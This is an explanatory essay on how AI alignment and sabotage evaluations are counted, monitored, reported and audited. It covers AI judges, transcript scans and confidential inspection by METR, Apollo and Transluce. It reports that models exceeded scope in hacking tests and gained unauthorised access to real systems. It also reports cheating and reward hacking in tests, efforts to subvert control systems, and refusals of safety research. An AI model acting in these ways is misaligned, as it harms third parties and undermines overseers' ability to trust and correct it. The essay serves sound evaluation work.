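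This calculation assumes the trials are independent, but evaluators often write a handful of scenarios and run each one many times, because a new scenario takes a person's time while another run takes only computation. Suppose a model always misbehaves in 10% of the situations it could meet and never in the rest, so its true rate is 10%. The chance that 300 trials all miss the misbehaviour depends on how many scenarios they cover.

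| How the 300 trials are divided | Chance of seeing no incident | 95% upper limit on the share of bad situations, if there was no incident |
|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, one run each | Practically zero | 1% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 runs each | 4% | 10% |
| 6 scenarios, 50 runs each | 53% | 39% |
| 1 scenario, 300 runs | 90% | 95% |

Repeat runs of a scenario add no information if the scenario fully determines the model's behaviour, and are as informative as runs of new scenarios if it makes no difference. Real models are somewhere in between. An evaluator who has seen no incidents can't estimate where, even with clustered standard errors, because the results don't vary. With a fixed budget, it's usually better to write more scenarios than to rerun the same ones. Even then, the scenarios cover only situations the evaluators thought of, which may differ from those the model meets in use.

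Refusals also shrink the sample, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues found that two of the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety-relevant research. If a model refused 100 of 300 trials, only 200 would test it for sabotage, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%. Evaluators should report refusals separately.

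Showing that a model sometimes misbehaves takes much less evidence. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Nine runs are plenty to show that the model can do this. The 95% interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%, but it applies only to this exercise, which ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

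### When an AI judge does the counting

Nobody has time to read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators often use a language model to flag suspicious ones. If incidents occur in a share p of transcripts, and the judge flags a share s of the real incidents and a share f of the harmless transcripts, then

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain an incident, and the judge catches 80% of incidents but also flags 1% of harmless transcripts. It will flag 8 real incidents and about 100 harmless transcripts. An evaluator who reported the share of transcripts flagged as the incident rate would report 1.08%, more than ten times the true 0.1%. A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 108 flagged transcripts. Finding the two missed incidents is much harder, because they are among the almost 9,900 transcripts that the judge passed.

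When UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by checking it against cases that people had found by hand. This is good practice, but those cases are probably the more obvious ones, so the monitor may miss more than UK AISI estimated. UK AISI describes the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds, which is correct only if the remaining false alarms are fewer than the missed cases.

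Searches of old transcripts can fail at an earlier stage, by missing relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had revealed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for an outside check by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and found a fourth incident.

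Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding four out of four known incidents is a weak test of a scan, since a scan that misses half of all incidents would pass about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. Planting artificial incidents of many kinds among the transcripts would be a stronger check. If the scan found all of 60 planted incidents, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 5%, at least for incidents like the planted ones. This would take one person a few days, which is little compared with the resources needed to scan 481 million transcripts.

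### What an evaluation has to record

The conditions of a test can change what a result means. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the UK AISI exercise, the evaluators had enabled internet access deliberately. Breaking into a real system is stronger evidence of misalignment if the model knew the system was real. To judge whether it knew, readers need the instructions, the network settings and what the model wrote.

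| What to record | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of the run | The provider had put a different model behind the same name |
| Full prompts | The instructions encouraged or forbade the behaviour |
| Surrounding software, tools and permissions | Two tests with the same name gave the model different abilities |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | One model had more chances to misbehave than another |
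| Transcripts and the judge's instructions | The judge misread an answer, or the task was impossible |

Researchers call the surrounding software the scaffold or harness. It passes messages between the model and its tools and decides when to stop.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, checked how much of this information well-known papers contain. They had found two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on one programming benchmark differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and an afternoon of reading didn't settle which score to cite. The audit covered eight papers that introduced benchmarks for AI agents and four that introduced older, static benchmarks, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper scored 0 on a field if the information was absent, 0.5 if it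 was partial and 1 if it was complete.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and computing environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model, sampling settings and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost of running the test | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers fully identified the computing environment. Some gave a label for the software image they used, but someone can later attach that label to a different image. A digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, would avoid this problem.

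The gap between the agent and static benchmark averages comes mostly from fields other than scaffold, above all cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls down the agent average, but by their own figures, leaving it out would lower that average slightly, to 0.36.

The audit is a small pilot of twelve papers, none of which is an alignment evaluation. One person scored each paper once, and scored two of the agent papers from only the abstract and code repository because the full text wouldn't load. The score measures only how completely a paper describes its test, so a badly designed test could get full marks. But alignment researchers use the same kinds of agents and scaffolds, so they have the same details to report and could also forget them.

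Every zero in the audit was due to an omission rather than a false statement. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that testing software record the details automatically, instead of relying on reviewers to notice what is missing. They wrote code that does this for two open-source agents, adding about 30 lines to each. Once the code is in place, each further record takes almost no work. This safeguard probably achieves more for the effort than any other reporting safeguard, although it catches only comparisons between tests that weren't really the same.

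Records are more useful if everybody keeps them in the same form. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes joint work by the UK institute and EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation. The coalition has developed a shared file format for results from any source. Results are now scattered across papers, leaderboards and company blogs in incompatible formats, and different testing programs can produce different scores for nominally the same test. With a shared format, a reader could see that two sabotage rates came from different scaffolds before comparing them. Evaluators would still have to check that the scenarios were realistic and the judge accurate.

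UK AISI reports that an international network of government AI institutes, to which it belongs, has agreed on broader advice. The network wants evaluators to check their results for significant problems even when resources are limited, for example by analysing transcripts. It also wants them to describe each evaluation separately, including how they tried to draw out the model's abilities. This detail matters in a sabotage test because a model that behaves well without pressure may behave differently when its instructions give it a reason to cheat.

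### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

Full records don't guarantee that anyone else can run the test. One of the models in the UK sabotage study was a pre-release snapshot, and companies also withdraw older models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of each run because, they say, providers sometimes replace the model behind a name without announcing it.

Once a model is no longer available, transcripts are the most valuable part of the artifact. Other researchers can't produce new runs, but they can read the old ones, apply a different judge and argue about which cases count as deception. This can reveal a bad judge or a broken task, but not whether the model would have behaved differently in untested situations.

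Publishing everything can also do harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators also keep scenarios secret so they can reuse them.

A partial solution is to publish a random sample of the scenarios and transcripts, with only the hazardous details removed. Someone outside the company should draw the sample so that the company can't pick the most flattering examples. This would take little work and let readers check the judge, but a small sample would probably contain no incidents if they are rare.

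### Inspection under confidentiality

The main alternative to public artifacts is to let outsiders inspect the private material and publish their conclusions. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six team members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

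Five days later METR published a review begun under older, stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every statement in the report was true. A checklist would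 be unlikely to catch this kind of error, because the company decides which examples to publish.

METR's next assessment involved much deeper access but produced less public evidence. It covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, a capability question rather than an alignment one, but it shows how the new terms work in practice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

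METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could at least describe which important evidence it had to leave out.

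METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team with the same access would therefore be valuable. Readers would have more reason to trust a conclusion that both teams reached independently, and any disagreement would show how much depended on judgement.

#### OpenAI's narrower programme

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the systems that keep them under control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

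The fourth project is the closest to a baseline audit of alignment research. Transluce, a research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They want to find out how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

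OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the programme falls well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

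*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which are stricter about publishing information from employees than from documents. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

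That right to explain the gaps makes the arrangement much more useful, because without it readers couldn't tell whether investigators had found nothing wrong or had never seen the relevant evidence. This may soon matter, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that limited access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

#### Is it worth the cost?

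Confidential inspection takes the most work of these safeguards. Apollo's pilot alone will take 24 person-months, and few people have the necessary expertise but no financial interest in one of the companies. It catches errors that the others can't, such as a misleading selection of examples or a conclusion that rests on thin private evidence. In an earlier case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic had based a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6's abilities mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

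Inspectors can also see problems that never reach the final model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, and that safety depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model. These are good reasons to want inspectors inside the company, but weaker reasons to do without public tests, because a reader who doubts an inspector's conclusion cannot repeat the work. Inspectors with complete logs could, for example, count the runs that a company left out and publish that number even if the logs had to stay secret.

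### Fixing the analysis in advance

Evaluators can more easily leave out unwelcome runs when nobody else knows how many they planned. In *preregistration*, researchers record their hypotheses, tests and analysis before they see the data.

Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs, and its developer writes 20 tests with 50 independent runs each. Any one test has about an 8% chance of showing no cheating, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 80%. The full data would contain about 50 incidents, yet the developer could truthfully report only a test with none. This resembles the lucky-run case, except that the developer picks the lowest score instead of the highest. A public plan that listed all 20 tests would expose the omission.

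Machine learning researchers have tried preregistration only on a small scale. Workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019, and at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, invited authors to submit a proposal for review before they ran the experiments. This lets reviewers ask for a better-tuned baseline while there is still time to run one. The workshops were too small to show whether preregistration reduces illusory progress, and it has not become a normal route to publication at the main conferences.

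A plan for a sabotage evaluation would have to specify the scenarios, the number of runs, the judge's instructions, what counts as an incident and what happens to refusals and broken runs. *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run* similarly advises evaluators to freeze any benchmark before they know the result, because they may otherwise remove confusing examples or rewrite prompts that produced poor answers. Writing the plan might take a few days. If the scenarios are hazardous, the evaluators could deposit the plan with an outside reviewer and publish only its date and the number of tests.

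Safety evaluators already do part of what preregistration involves. Before their OpenAI pilots produced any results, Apollo and Transluce published what they would assess and what they expected to report, so neither can drop a topic without readers noticing if the results are bad. A full preregistration would also specify which results would count against each claim.

Company risk thresholds work similarly, because they define in advance which findings should cause concern. They lose this value if a company can revise them without explanation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since its previous report. Such a change can be justified, but readers need to know how the models measure up against both the old and new thresholds.

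Preregistration is a poor fit for open-ended searches, because nobody can write a detailed plan for finding an unknown problem. METR's work at OpenAI, for example, includes looking for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and METR plans to adjust its searches as it learns more. Investigators can explore freely first, then preregister a test of whatever they find and run it on new scenarios, much as researchers choose a model on validation data and score it on test data.
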